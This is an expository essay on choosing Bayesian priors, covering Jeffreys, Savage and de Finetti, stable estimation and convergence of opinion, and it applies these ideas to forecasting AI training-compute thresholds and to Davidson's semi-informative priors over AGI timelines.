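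Savage then turned to Jeffreys, who was willing to represent ignorance of a quantity by a density that is constant along the whole number line. The usual complaint is that such a prior is improper, meaning that the total area under it is infinite instead of 1. This did not bother Savage much, because mathematicians can make sense of a uniform distribution on the whole line by relaxing one of the standard rules of probability. His more serious objection was that the result "does not really represent the initial opinion of anybody", and surely not an opinion that everybody ought to hold.

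Kass and Wasserman describe a flat prior on the real line as the limit of uniform distributions between −n and n as n grows without limit. The probability in any fixed interval shrinks towards zero, so a person who held the limiting opinion would give probability zero to the quantity lying between minus a billion and a billion, or in any wider finite interval. If she held a flat prior over the positive numbers for a potato's weight, she would be certain that the potato weighed more than the Earth.

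Savage still thought the constant density was useful, because with a good enough measurement, many people's real priors lead to nearly the same posterior as the constant one. He criticized Jeffreys for offering "a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion".

### Jeffreys and the appeal to convention

In 1963 Jeffreys answered Savage's point about definitions by asking, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman interpret this as meaning that scientists can use agreed rules for choosing priors without needing a formal account of ignorance. This was far from his 1931 view that a given set of data gives a proposition exactly one probability, and that anyone who assigns a different one "is simply wrong". Because of that earlier view, Savage classed him as a "necessarist", someone who thinks that the evidence justifies only one opinion.

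Jeffreys had removed that passage by the second edition of the same book, in 1957. Two years earlier, he had written that there might be many equally good methods, in which case scientists could choose among them "by international agreement", as they had chosen units of measurement. In later editions of his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote that in a different world the International Research Council would decide the matter. Kass (2009), in *The Importance of Jeffreys's Legacy*, attributes some of the confusion about Jeffreys to these changes, which Jeffreys made in response to his critics.

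In 1961 he still described a stage of inquiry when an investigator has no opinion about a hypothesis. He wanted equal probabilities at that stage, because unequal ones would express confidence in one side. A subjectivist asks for no special justification whether the probabilities are equal or unequal and so, as Kass and Wasserman observe, has no pressing need for a way to express ignorance.

Jeffreys's most influential rule, from 1946, was meant to make the choice of scale unnecessary. It sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much an experiment can be expected to reveal about the unknown quantity at each of its possible values. Whatever scale a statistician starts from, the rule leads to the same prior once she converts between scales. But it makes the prior depend on the experiment. Suppose that p is a coin's chance of landing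 heads:

- If she plans a fixed number of tosses, the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)).
- If she plans to toss until the first head, it is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)).

Now suppose the coin lands tails and then heads. If she had planned two tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. If she had planned to stop at the first head, it is 0.4. The coin and the results are the same in both cases, and so is the likelihood, p(1 − p).

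Lindley (2009), in *Comment*, regards it as an error to let the prior depend on the experiment's design. He attended Jeffreys's lectures at Cambridge in 1946–47, and points out that Jeffreys considered the chance a real feature of the world, so ignorance of it should not depend on how somebody meant to study it. Lindley blames the search for objectivity "in the form of a definition of ignorance", and thinks the mistake opened the way for de Finetti and Savage. An objective Bayesian could reply, correctly, that the design sometimes reflects what the experimenter already believes, but the prior is then a report of those beliefs again.

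Many later statisticians followed Jeffreys in treating the choice of prior as a convention. Kass and Wasserman found that by the 1990s hardly anyone claimed that a particular prior was truly noninformative, and that most of the literature treated such priors much like the default options in a computer package. According to *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010), the old debate over the principle of indifference has lost its appeal because statisticians now see priors as reference tools. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of a different approach to statistical uncertainty, shares Norton's view that a probability distribution cannot represent ignorance, and calls the attempt "an impossible task".

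People who defend a flat prior as a convention concede most of what de Finetti wanted, since a prior adopted by agreement does not follow from ignorance. They can still avoid his conclusion that the user has stated an opinion, because a person can follow a convention without believing in it. But then she need not believe the posterior either, since it is what someone who did hold the conventional prior should now think.

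Jeffreys's comparison with units of measurement is also weaker than it looks. Converting miles into kilometres leaves the distance unchanged, but switching from a prior that is flat on compute to one that is flat on its logarithm changes the forecast from 0.00001 to 0.5. An international agreement on which prior to use would therefore affect the forecast. Kass recalls that Jeffreys admitted the choice of prior was somewhat arbitrary, but thought this a minor difficulty in practice because a large body of data leaves the prior with little influence. Kass and Wasserman accept that defence for large samples, but call it dangerous to put faith in any default prior when samples are small. A forecaster who asks how much computing an unbuilt AI system will need has no direct observations of that quantity.

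## When evidence makes the choice of prior unimportant

Scientists use flat priors every day and mostly get sensible answers. Subjectivists need to explain why, since they regard a flat prior as an opinion that hardly anybody holds. Savage's explanation was that when the measurements are good, a person can use a flat prior as a convenient substitute for her own prior without believing it.

### Weighing a potato

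Savage worked through the example of a person holding a potato in the London discussion he published with colleagues. She cannot write down a density for its weight, but she can answer some questions about her opinion. If somebody told her that the potato weighed either 146 or 147 grams, to the nearest gram, she would probably accept close to even odds on either, which means that her density is nearly as high around 146 as around 147. By asking herself more questions like this, she might satisfy herself that the density varies by only a few per cent over any stretch of 10 grams between 100 and 300, and that it is nowhere as much as a thousand times higher than its lowest value in that range.

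She now puts the potato on a balance whose errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The reading is 174.3 grams. By Bayes's theorem, her posterior density at any weight w is proportional to

e^(−(174.3 − w)²/2) × her prior density at w

The exponential is the likelihood, which equals 1 at the reading, about 0.6 one gram away, 0.01 three grams away and less than 0.000004 five grams away. Only weights between about 169 and 179 grams therefore matter much. Her prior is nearly constant over that range, and multiplying the likelihood by a constant makes no difference once she rescales the result to have a total area of 1. Outside that range, her prior is not nearly high enough to make up for the tiny likelihood. Her posterior is very nearly a normal distribution centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram. She can be 95 per cent sure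 that the weight is within about 2 grams of the reading, although she never wrote down a prior.

Many statistics teachers would object to that last sentence, because in the theory they teach, probabilities apply to the readings of a balance and not to the weight of a particular potato. Savage knew that such conclusions were ridiculed in classrooms, but he thought that for a person with a prior like this one, the conclusion was "not ridiculous but true".

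The choice of scale, which made so much difference to the forecasts of training compute, hardly matters here. If the prior is limited to the range from 100 to 300 grams and is flat on the weight, the posterior is centred on 174.300 grams. If it is flat on the logarithm of the weight over the same range, the centre is 174.294 grams, and if it is flat on the reciprocal, 174.289 grams. These centres differ by at most 0.011 grams, which is far less than the balance's error of a gram.

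### Facts about the person

The argument requires the prior to be nearly constant near the reading and never enormously higher elsewhere. Savage warned that both conditions are "empirical facts about you and the potato". They can be false, and you can't tell from the balance whether they are.

Suppose she weighed a potato yesterday on the same balance, got 170.3 grams, and is almost certain that this is the same potato. Her prior now has a sharp peak at 170.3 grams and is far higher there than at today's reading of 174.3. She should roughly average the two readings, which centres her posterior on about 172.3 grams. If she used a flat prior, her estimate would be about 2 grams too high given what she believes, and she would be too uncertain, because two readings give a more precise estimate than one.

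The same reasoning applies to other quantities. Savage called it precise measurement, and statisticians now often call it stable estimation. To state it generally, take a region B of possible values that the evidence favours, and let m be the lowest prior density anywhere in B. Three numbers describe the situation:

- α limits the likelihood outside B. The area under the likelihood curve there is at most α times the area inside.
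- β limits how much the prior varies inside B, where it is never higher than (1 + β)m.
- K limits the prior outside B, where it is never higher than Km.

If A is the area under the likelihood curve inside B, the product of prior and likelihood has an area of at least mA inside B and at most KmαA outside. The posterior probability that the quantity lies outside B is therefore at most Kα. Inside B, the posterior density is between 1/(1 + β + Kα) and (1 + α)(1 + β) times the density a flat prior would have given.

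If B extends 5 grams either side of the potato's reading, α is about 0.0000006. If her prior varies by up to 5 per cent in B and K is 1,000, the probability that the weight lies outside B is below 0.0006, and her posterior density inside B is within about 5 per cent of what a flat prior would give. She needs only rough limits on her prior to reach this conclusion.

### Why flat priors usually work

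Many ordinary problems resemble weighing the potato because measurements are easy to repeat. Savage mentions the sex ratio at birth in post-war Germany. The proportion of boys among n births behaves much like a balance reading with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.0005 for a million births. Hardly anyone's prior for the sex ratio varies much over so small a range.

Even a hundred observations can make the choice of prior unimportant. The two statisticians who disagreed about a single trial had different priors, one flat on the chance of success and the other flat on the log-odds. After seeing one success, they gave probabilities of 0.67 and 0.99 to a second. If they had instead seen 51 successes in 100 trials, they would have given probabilities of 0.5098 and 0.5100 to a success on the next trial.

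Savage, drawing heavily on Jeffreys, extended the argument to variances, regression and other standard textbook topics. His formulas often resembled the familiar ones, but he interpreted them as approximations to a person's opinion. This seems a good explanation of why scientists who never think about priors do so well. It also means that their success offers forecasters only limited reassurance, because those scientists had sharp evidence.

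Savage's own counterexample is the legend of King Hiero, who suspects his goldsmiths of adulterating a crown and has Archimedes measure its density. In one version, the king is sure that they cheated and wants to know only whether the crown is denser or less dense than gold. He is fairly confident that the difference is smaller than twice the standard deviation of Archimedes's measurement. If the measured difference is close to zero, as he expects, his conclusion will depend heavily on the exact shape of his prior near zero, which he may not know precisely enough. Savage thought the experiment would then leave the king in a quandary, and that any theory that reached a conclusion without using his initial opinion went too far.

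When there are more unknowns than observations, even a great deal of data may not make the choice of prior unimportant. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, accepts that a person can justify a posterior without a prior she believes in, provided that all reasonable priors give practically the same one. He argues that this fails in models with very many unknowns. Suppose someone spreads her belief about each of 10,000 quantities evenly between 0 and 1 and treats them as independent. This makes her 95 per cent sure that the average of the first 5,000 differs from the average of the rest by less than about 0.011, though she may feel that she has said very little. Ritov asks whether people are committed to such implications. Analysts can sometimes check whether a prior matters by trying others, but they need a range of priors that somebody might actually hold.

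### Convergence of opinion

Stable estimation concerns one body of evidence. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage also showed what a person should expect if evidence of the same kind keeps arriving. He considered rival hypotheses that each assign definite probabilities to the results of repeated, independent observations. By Bayes's theorem, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods.

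Suppose that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.7 or 0.5, and that it is in fact 0.7. A head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 0.7/0.5, and a tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises, on average, by

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

per toss. Savage proved that this average is positive for any two hypotheses unless they give the same probabilities to every result. The odds on the truth therefore tend to grow exponentially. If 100 tosses give 70 heads, they multiply the odds on 0.7 by about 3,700. The table shows what four people would then believe, and what they would believe if the next 100 tosses also gave 70 heads.

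| Prior probability that the chance is 0.7 | After 100 tosses | After 200 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.99999993 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.000000004 | 0.00001 |

Savage thought that whatever objectivity scientists have comes from this process, in which people start with different opinions and evidence brings them together. He added that the opinions become similar but never identical, and that convergence is not uniform. In the coin example, each tenfold increase in a person's initial doubt takes about 28 more tosses to overcome. However many tosses the experimenters plan, there is some prior, neither 0 nor 1, that the results will barely shift. If someone starts at exactly zero, no evidence will move her, because zero times any number is zero.

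The statistician R. A. Fisher argued that if large samples make the prior unimportant, we should be able to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage and colleagues record that Savage thought this was a mistake. After any given amount of evidence, people whose priors were different enough can still have very different posteriors.

Later mathematicians worked out the conditions for convergence. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that rational and "not too opinionated" people will agree, given enough common data. Roughly, "not too opinionated" means that no one gives probability zero to anything another person considers possible. Their agreement does not guarantee that they are right. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain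 that if an observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian's estimates approach the truth as long as her prior does not exclude it. With infinitely many possible outcomes, that condition is not enough.

In the coin example, everybody also agreed on what each hypothesis implied about the tosses. People who disagree about what the hypotheses imply can move apart when they see the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each give a drug a 0.5 probability of working, and a newspaper reports that it works. Ann, who thinks the newspaper gets such stories right 90 per cent of the time, moves to 0.9, while Ben, who thinks it gets them right only 40 per cent of the time, moves to 0.4. Both are coherent. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a finite amount of shared evidence does not protect ideally rational people from this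 kind of polarization, and that even an endless stream of it may not.

### When a capability has not appeared

Forecasters of an unprecedented event rarely have evidence as precise as a balance reading. The forecasters in the earlier example are sure that C, the training compute that some capability requires, lies between 10^26 and 10^36 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 operations, and the model lacks the capability. How much should this change their probability that 10^31 operations would be enough?

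Some assumptions simplify the calculation. C is a fixed threshold that better algorithms do not lower. A model has the capability if and only if it was trained with at least C operations, and the developer's tests would detect the capability. The forecasters learn nothing from how close the model came to having it.

On these assumptions, the likelihood of the failure is 0 if C is at most 10^27 and 1 if C is anything higher. Each forecaster removes the part of her distribution up to 10^27 and scales up what remains. If F(c) is her prior probability that C is at most c, her new probability is

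P(C ≤ 10^31 | C > 10^27) = (F(10^31) − F(10^27)) / (1 − F(10^27))

The sceptic in the table is the forecaster whose density rises in a straight line with the order of magnitude.

| Prior | P(C ≤ 10^31) before | P(C ≤ 10^31) after |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.44 |
| The sceptic's | 0.25 | (0.25 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.24 |
| Flat on C | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The log-uniform forecaster's probability is still about 44,000 times that of the forecaster whose prior is flat on C. The failure rules out values of C below 10^27 but does not favour any value above 10^27 over another. A forecaster who thought C twice as likely to lie between 10^33 and 10^34 as between 10^29 and 10^30 still thinks so.

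In terms of the general condition, the evidence favours a region B that spans nine orders of magnitude. The sceptic's density on the logarithmic scale rises tenfold across B, so β is 9, compared with 0.05 for the potato. The density of the forecaster who is flat on C rises a billionfold on the same scale. If either of them replaced her prior with a log-uniform one, she would be adopting somebody else's forecast rather than approximating her own.

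More failures would do little to make the forecasters agree. If a model trained with 10^30 operations also lacked the capability, their three probabilities would be about 0.17, 0.11 and 0.000009. A success would make them agree immediately. If a model trained with 10^28 operations had the capability, all three would be certain that 10^31 was enough, but by then nobody would need the forecast.

Relaxing the assumptions can make the evidence weaker or stronger. Suppose that even a large enough training run has a 50 per cent chance of failing because the developer uses the wrong method. The failure at 10^27 then lowers the log-uniform forecaster's probability only to 0.47. But developers often learn from how close a model came to succeeding. If test scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of compute, a forecaster can extrapolate them, and some values of C above 10^27 will fit the scores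 better than others. That could make her prior over C much less important. She would need to assume that the trend continues beyond the largest model anyone has trained, and people with the same scores may disagree about that. Savage regarded even the standard assumptions behind a likelihood as opinions, though ones that everyone involved in an experiment may happen to share.

### A perfect safety record

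In his London lecture, Savage mentioned the similar problem of inferring an upper limit on a danger from a perfect safety record. He thought such problems could still yield "useful inequalities", but he called a theory "a false servant" if it appears to give an exact answer when the problem does not justify one.

Suppose a factory has operated for 1,000 days without an accident, and each day carries the same unknown chance of one. One engineer's prior is flat on that chance, and another's is log-uniform between one in a billion and 1. After the 1,000 days, both are at least 95 per cent sure that the daily chance is below 0.003. But the first puts the probability of an accident tomorrow at about 0.001, and the second at about 0.00008, roughly a thirteenth as much. A manager can ignore their disagreement if she needs to know only that the daily chance is probably below 0.003, but not if she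 is buying insurance.

Forecasters of training compute can look for inequalities too. On the simplifying assumptions above, the failure at 10^27 operations cannot raise the probability that 10^31 would be enough, whatever the forecaster's prior. A forecaster with only a vague prior can also put a lower bound on her new probability. Suppose she puts the probability that 10^31 would be enough between 0.3 and 0.6, and the probability that 10^27 would be enough at no more than 0.1. After the failure, her probability for 10^31 should lie between (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.22, and 0.6. That range is wide enough to include both the log-uniform forecaster's 0.44 and the sceptic's 0.24.

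## How a personal prior can be criticised

Forecasters can still argue about their priors when their evidence is too weak to bring them to agreement, although subjectivism may seem to leave them no grounds for doing so. If a coherent belief needs no justification, a forecaster can answer every critic by repeating that she holds it.

People who ask a forecaster to justify her prior may want either of two things. A philosopher may want a justification for holding the belief at all, such as a rule that makes it the right response to ignorance. Subjectivists think that nobody has or needs such a justification. But once the forecaster publishes her belief or asks a government to act on it, other people will want reasons to rely on it, and the coherence of her beliefs is not such a reason.

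A critic can also look for conflicts among a person's own beliefs. Someone who states a prior puts numbers on a few events, but she has opinions about thousands of others, most of which she has never quantified. Her stated credences may fit together and still conflict with those opinions, or with evidence she accepts. If a critic finds such a conflict, the person's beliefs as a whole are incoherent, and by her own standard she has to change something. The critic needs no theory about which prior is correct. De Finetti saw nothing odd in debating the merits of rival priors, and he called it "an extremely strange and untenable position" to dismiss every choice as equally arbitrary.

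Statisticians who don't use priors also make choices that they have to defend. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, suggests that a Bayesian who is asked "where did you get that prior?" can ask her colleague where he got his sample space, the set of all results that the experiment might have produced. Standard significance tests depend on it. Suppose a botanist starts with 20 plants and finishes with 17 because three died. The usual test considers only experiments with exactly 17 plants, although a repetition might well end with 16 or 19. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian's prior is a good one.

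### Following a prior to its consequences

De Finetti recommended extending a set of probabilities to other events, using the laws of probability, and asking whether the results agree with what one really thinks. Suppose a project manager gives a probability of 0.7 to finishing a building on time. The work has three stages, and a delay in any of them would delay the whole. Asked about the stages, she gives 0.8 to the first, 0.8 to the second if the first is on time, and 0.8 to the third if the first two are. But

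0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so she can't keep all four numbers. She might lower the 0.7, or she might decide that she was too gloomy about the stages. De Finetti quotes Lindley's 1971 book *Making Decisions* on this point: "no probabilities are any more basic than any others". Her first answer has no special authority, and neither do the answers that a critic later drew out of her.

A person can use the same reasoning to measure a belief too faint to state directly, as in the test de Finetti took from Good and Savage. Suppose a man claims to foresee how coins will land. He will call every toss correctly if the claim is true and half of them if he is guessing, so each correct call doubles the odds that it is true. Someone who would want twenty correct calls before she reached even odds started at odds of 1 to 2^20, or about one in a million. If she had earlier put her prior at one in a thousand,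 a critic could point out that ten correct calls should be enough.

Many people would answer that no number of correct calls would persuade them, because after the first ten they would start looking for a trick. Their answer shows that the calculation wrongly left out the hypothesis that the man is cheating. A successful cheat would also call every toss correctly, so a run of correct calls is no evidence for foresight over cheating. De Finetti warned against such omissions, calling it "much more arbitrary and dangerous" to discard an improbable hypothesis than to give it a small probability.

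When a prior covers several quantities, its consequences can be hard to calculate, so statisticians often simulate them. In a prior predictive check, they draw values at random from the prior, use those values to generate imaginary data, and see whether the data look like anything they would expect to observe. For example, a statistician who wants to be vague about the average height of adults in a town might choose a normal distribution centred on 170 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 100. If she simulates a hundred towns, the average height will be below zero in about four and above three metres in about ten. She doesn't believe such averages are possible, so this prior does not express her opinion. A few measurements would make the mistake harmless, but it would affect any forecast she made before measuring anyone.

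These tests cannot refute a prior if the person who holds it accepts all its consequences. The statistician's flat prior on the log-odds made her 99 per cent sure of a second success after she had seen one, but she could reply that this is what she thinks. Other people would still learn from the tests what they would have to believe to agree with her.

### Good and bad reasons for changing a prior

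For de Finetti, whether a person may change her prior after seeing where it leads depends on her purpose. If she wants to reach a decision that she prefers for other reasons, the change is "obviously incorrect and usually dishonest". But if she explores some simple inferences to find out what her stated opinion means, she can revise it honestly, because her judgement about a consequence may be more reliable than her direct guess at the prior.

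Outsiders can't see a person's purpose in choosing a prior, but they can check whether she meets another of de Finetti's requirements by using the same prior for every inference and decision that depends on the same hypotheses. Suppose an official puts the probability that a dam will fail at 1 per cent when she sets the insurance budget and at 10 per cent when she applies for repair funds. She may have raised the second figure because a failure would do so much harm. But the decision already accounts for the harm separately, so she counts it twice if she also lets it raise the probability. De Finetti compared this mistake to shortening the metre to charge more for something, which would disrupt the prices of everything else measured in metres, square metres or cubic metres. The official is also incoherent, since anyone who could trade bets with her at both figures would be certain to profit.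 Lindley thought that the statistician Abraham Wald, who founded modern decision theory, had neglected whether separate analyses were consistent with each other.

Some Bayesians ask for more than consistency. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, say that an analyst who sets a number in a model to 2.5 should not defend it "just because that is our belief". They want a "paper trail" that leads from outside information, through the assumptions, to the conclusions. Where the information leaves other options open, they would like the analyst to try those too. A strict subjectivist could object that a prior is still a belief without a paper trail. That is a good answer to someone who says the analyst needs permission to hold the belief, but it does not help a reader decide whether to rely on the number. Gelman and Hennig see no conflict between priors and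 openness, because a stated prior lets readers see a researcher's starting point.

### What a flat prior on a success rate predicts

These tests work especially well on the oldest flat prior in statistics. Consider a series of trials that can each succeed or fail, and a person who spreads her belief evenly over the unknown chance θ of success. Her probability for any particular sequence with m successes in n trials is the average of θ^m(1 − θ)^(n−m) over all values of θ from 0 to 1:

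∫₀¹ θ^m (1 − θ)^(n−m) dθ = m! (n − m)! / (n + 1)!

where m! stands for m × (m − 1) × … × 1.

De Finetti's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one white ball and one black and gains a ball of the drawn colour after each draw. In a sequence of n draws, m of them white, the first white ball comes from an urn with one white ball in it, the second from an urn with two, and so on. The white draws therefore contribute a factor of 1 × 2 × … × m to the sequence's probability, and the black draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × (n − m). The total number of balls grows from 2 at the first draw to n + 1 at the last, so we divide by 2 × 3 × … × (n + 1). The probability is again m! (n − m)! / (n + 1)!.

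A person with a flat prior on θ will therefore make the same bets as someone who thinks they are watching a Pólya urn. She may say that she knows nothing about the trials, but she expects each success to make further successes more likely, and at a definite rate. She also considers every total number of successes equally probable. There are n!/(m! (n − m)!) sequences with m successes, and multiplying this by the probability of each sequence gives 1/(n + 1), whatever m is. In ten trials, she gives no successes, five successes and ten successes a probability of 1/11 each. Hardly anyone believes this about ten tosses of a coin from their pocket.

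Statisticians call the urn's formula for the next draw, (m + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace used it to conclude that someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days should give a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) to its rising tomorrow.

### Laplace's rule and the first decade of AI

In 2021 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a long report that starts with Laplace's rule and ends by rejecting it. Davidson wanted to know when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is widely considered the start of AI as a field. Each year she learns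 how much effort has gone into the field and whether it has produced AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what she could reasonably believe by 2021, and he presented his probabilities as degrees of belief, not objective chances.

To apply Laplace's rule, she treats each year as a trial. Drawing the white ball stands for success, and each year of failure adds a black ball. The urn started with one of each, so after 64 failures, by 2020, it holds one white ball and 65 black. In general, if an urn holds one white ball and b black ones, the probability that the next n draws are all black is

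b/(b + 1) × (b + 1)/(b + 2) × … × (b + n − 1)/(b + n) = b/(b + n)

because everything in between cancels. With b = 65 and n = 16, the probability of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 65/81. That leaves 16/81, or about 20 per cent, for AGI.

Someone who saw only the 20 per cent forecast might have accepted it. Davidson also calculated that, in 1956, the same prior implied a probability of 1/2 that AGI would arrive in the first year of research and 10/11 that it would arrive within ten years. He thought these probabilities far too high, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He could not reject them and keep the 20 per cent, because lowering the starting probability also lowers the later forecast.

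Of 1,000 histories simulated from the flat prior behind Laplace's rule, about 500 have AGI in the first year and only about 15 reach 2020 without it. Surprising things do happen, but someone who had also taken a more sceptical prior seriously would have almost abandoned the flat one by 2020. Suppose that in 1956 she gave equal weight to the flat prior and to one that put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1/300. About 824 of 1,000 histories simulated from the sceptical prior reach 2020 without AGI. By Bayes's theorem, her weight on the flat prior in 2020 is 15.4/(15.4 + 823.7), or less than 2 per cent.

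Davidson also objected that the rule's early forecasts depend on what counts as a trial. If a trial lasts two years, the probability of AGI in the first decade is 5/6. If it lasts a month, the probability is 120/121. This is the familiar problem of scale, because a prior that is flat on the monthly chance of success is not flat on the yearly chance. The difference fades as evidence accumulates. With one-month trials, the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 192/961, which is still about 20 per cent. The choice of prior continues to matter, however, as other starting points show.

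### Reference classes in place of indifference

Davidson kept the urn but changed its starting contents. With one white ball and 299 black balls, the probability of success in the first trial, which he called the first-trial probability, is 1/300. The cancelling formula still works.

| | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in the first year | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| AGI in the first ten years | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 10/309 ≈ 0.03 |
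| AGI in the first 64 years | 64/65 ≈ 0.98 | 64/363 ≈ 0.18 |
| AGI in the next 16 years, if not before | 16/81 ≈ 0.20 | 16/379 ≈ 0.04 |

This change also let him deal with the length of a trial. Suppose he thinks the first 20 years had a 10 per cent chance of success. He then needs 180 black balls with yearly trials or 2,160 with monthly trials, and either urn gives AGI a probability of about 36 per cent in the first century. But he has to begin with an opinion about a stretch of time, which he can't get from indifference.

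Davidson based his opinion on reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble the one in question. He used four of them to limit the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Relevance to AGI, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
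| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the class he found most relevant, Davidson listed eleven successful efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his conservative estimate gave AGI only a 25 per cent chance in its first century. Solving 100/(b + 100) = 1/4 gives b = 300 black balls, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He used the class of technologies under development in 2020 as a check of the kind de Finetti recommended. If the same reasoning implied that scientists would complete several transformative technologies every decade, Davidson would not believe it and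 would have to lower the figure.

He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives forecasts for 2036 of between 1.5 and 9 per cent. He considered all the arguments behind this range fairly weak, and thought someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

He chose how quickly to learn from failure in a similar way. An urn with ten white balls and 990 black gives the same first-trial probability as one white and 99 black, but each new black ball makes less difference to it. (The mathematics also allows fractions of a ball.) Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success:

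| White balls at the start | Probability for the next year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 |
| 1 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 |

Davidson thought the fall to 1/600 was much too large, since 50 years of failure is not very surprising to someone who began at 1/100. With ten white balls, he thought the probability would fall too little, even after a century of failure. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1 for the number of white balls. He judged these values by how much he thought a person should learn from 50 years of failure, since he had no direct opinion about how many white balls an imaginary urn should contain.

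Working out a prior's consequences can also catch simple mistakes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's report, gives his preferred first-trial probability as 4 per cent. That figure is actually the forecast for 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4 per cent would imply a 29 per cent chance of AGI by 1966, and someone who rejected Laplace's rule for its high early probabilities would be unlikely to choose it.

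### From 4 per cent to 8 per cent

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore defined a trial in two other ways. In the first, each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general, and his forecast for 2036 rose to 8 per cent. In the second, each 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system counts as a trial. This raised the forecast to 15 per cent, partly because he expected spending on computing to grow quickly.

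For his central estimate, he gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 per cent and put the remaining 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. He then updated these weights on the failure to develop AGI by 2020, which gave a probability of about 8 per cent for AGI by 2036. More cautious inputs gave 1 per cent, and more aggressive inputs gave 18 per cent.

If a prior allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast, and Davidson used this effect as another test. Suppose someone starts out 20 per cent sure that AGI is impossible, with a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible. The 64 failures are so surprising under that 1/10 assumption that by 2020 she is 67 per cent sure AGI is impossible, and her forecast for 2036 is 5.9 per cent. If she had started at 1/100, her forecast would be 6.3 per cent. Davidson found the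 large shift towards impossibility implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

Sceptics must also accept the consequences of their priors. If each calendar year counts as a trial, a forecast of 1.5 per cent requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000. Someone who makes this forecast must think it was reasonable in 1956 to expect that research would need about a thousand years to have an even chance of success. She can't justify the forecast by the 64 years of failure, because they hardly change a prior that low.

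Davidson described the inputs as highly subjective, set the weights by intuition, and wrote that "different people using this framework would arrive at different results". The work also made him suspicious of priors justified by simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and he advised forecasters to base their priors on reference classes wherever they could. De Finetti would have agreed with most of this, though he might have objected to the hope that a reference class could replace an opinion. Choosing the class and judging how closely AGI resembles its members also require opinion, but readers can examine that opinion more easily than a bare number.

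A critic can also appeal to evidence that the forecaster accepts but has not used. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving. He admitted that this made his near-term probabilities too high, since in 2021 one could perhaps rule out AGI in the next five years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowered his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent. The omitted evidence can also raise the probability. AI systems have improved greatly since 2021, and a forecaster who relied on the 8 per cent today would be ignoring most of what she knows about AI.

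### Objections to the first trial

Every version of the urn assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success. In de Finetti's terms, the forecaster judges the trials exchangeable, so their order makes no difference to her. He insisted that this judgement is subjective, although he thought it less so for repeated tosses of one coin than for tosses of different coins. The years 1957 and 2019 look more like tosses of different coins. NASA began work in 1958 and had no chance of landing anyone on the Moon that year, but by 1969 it had the rockets, the computers and the practice. If AGI also depends on earlier discoveries, the first year of research had almost no chance of success, and it makes little sense to start from that year's probability.

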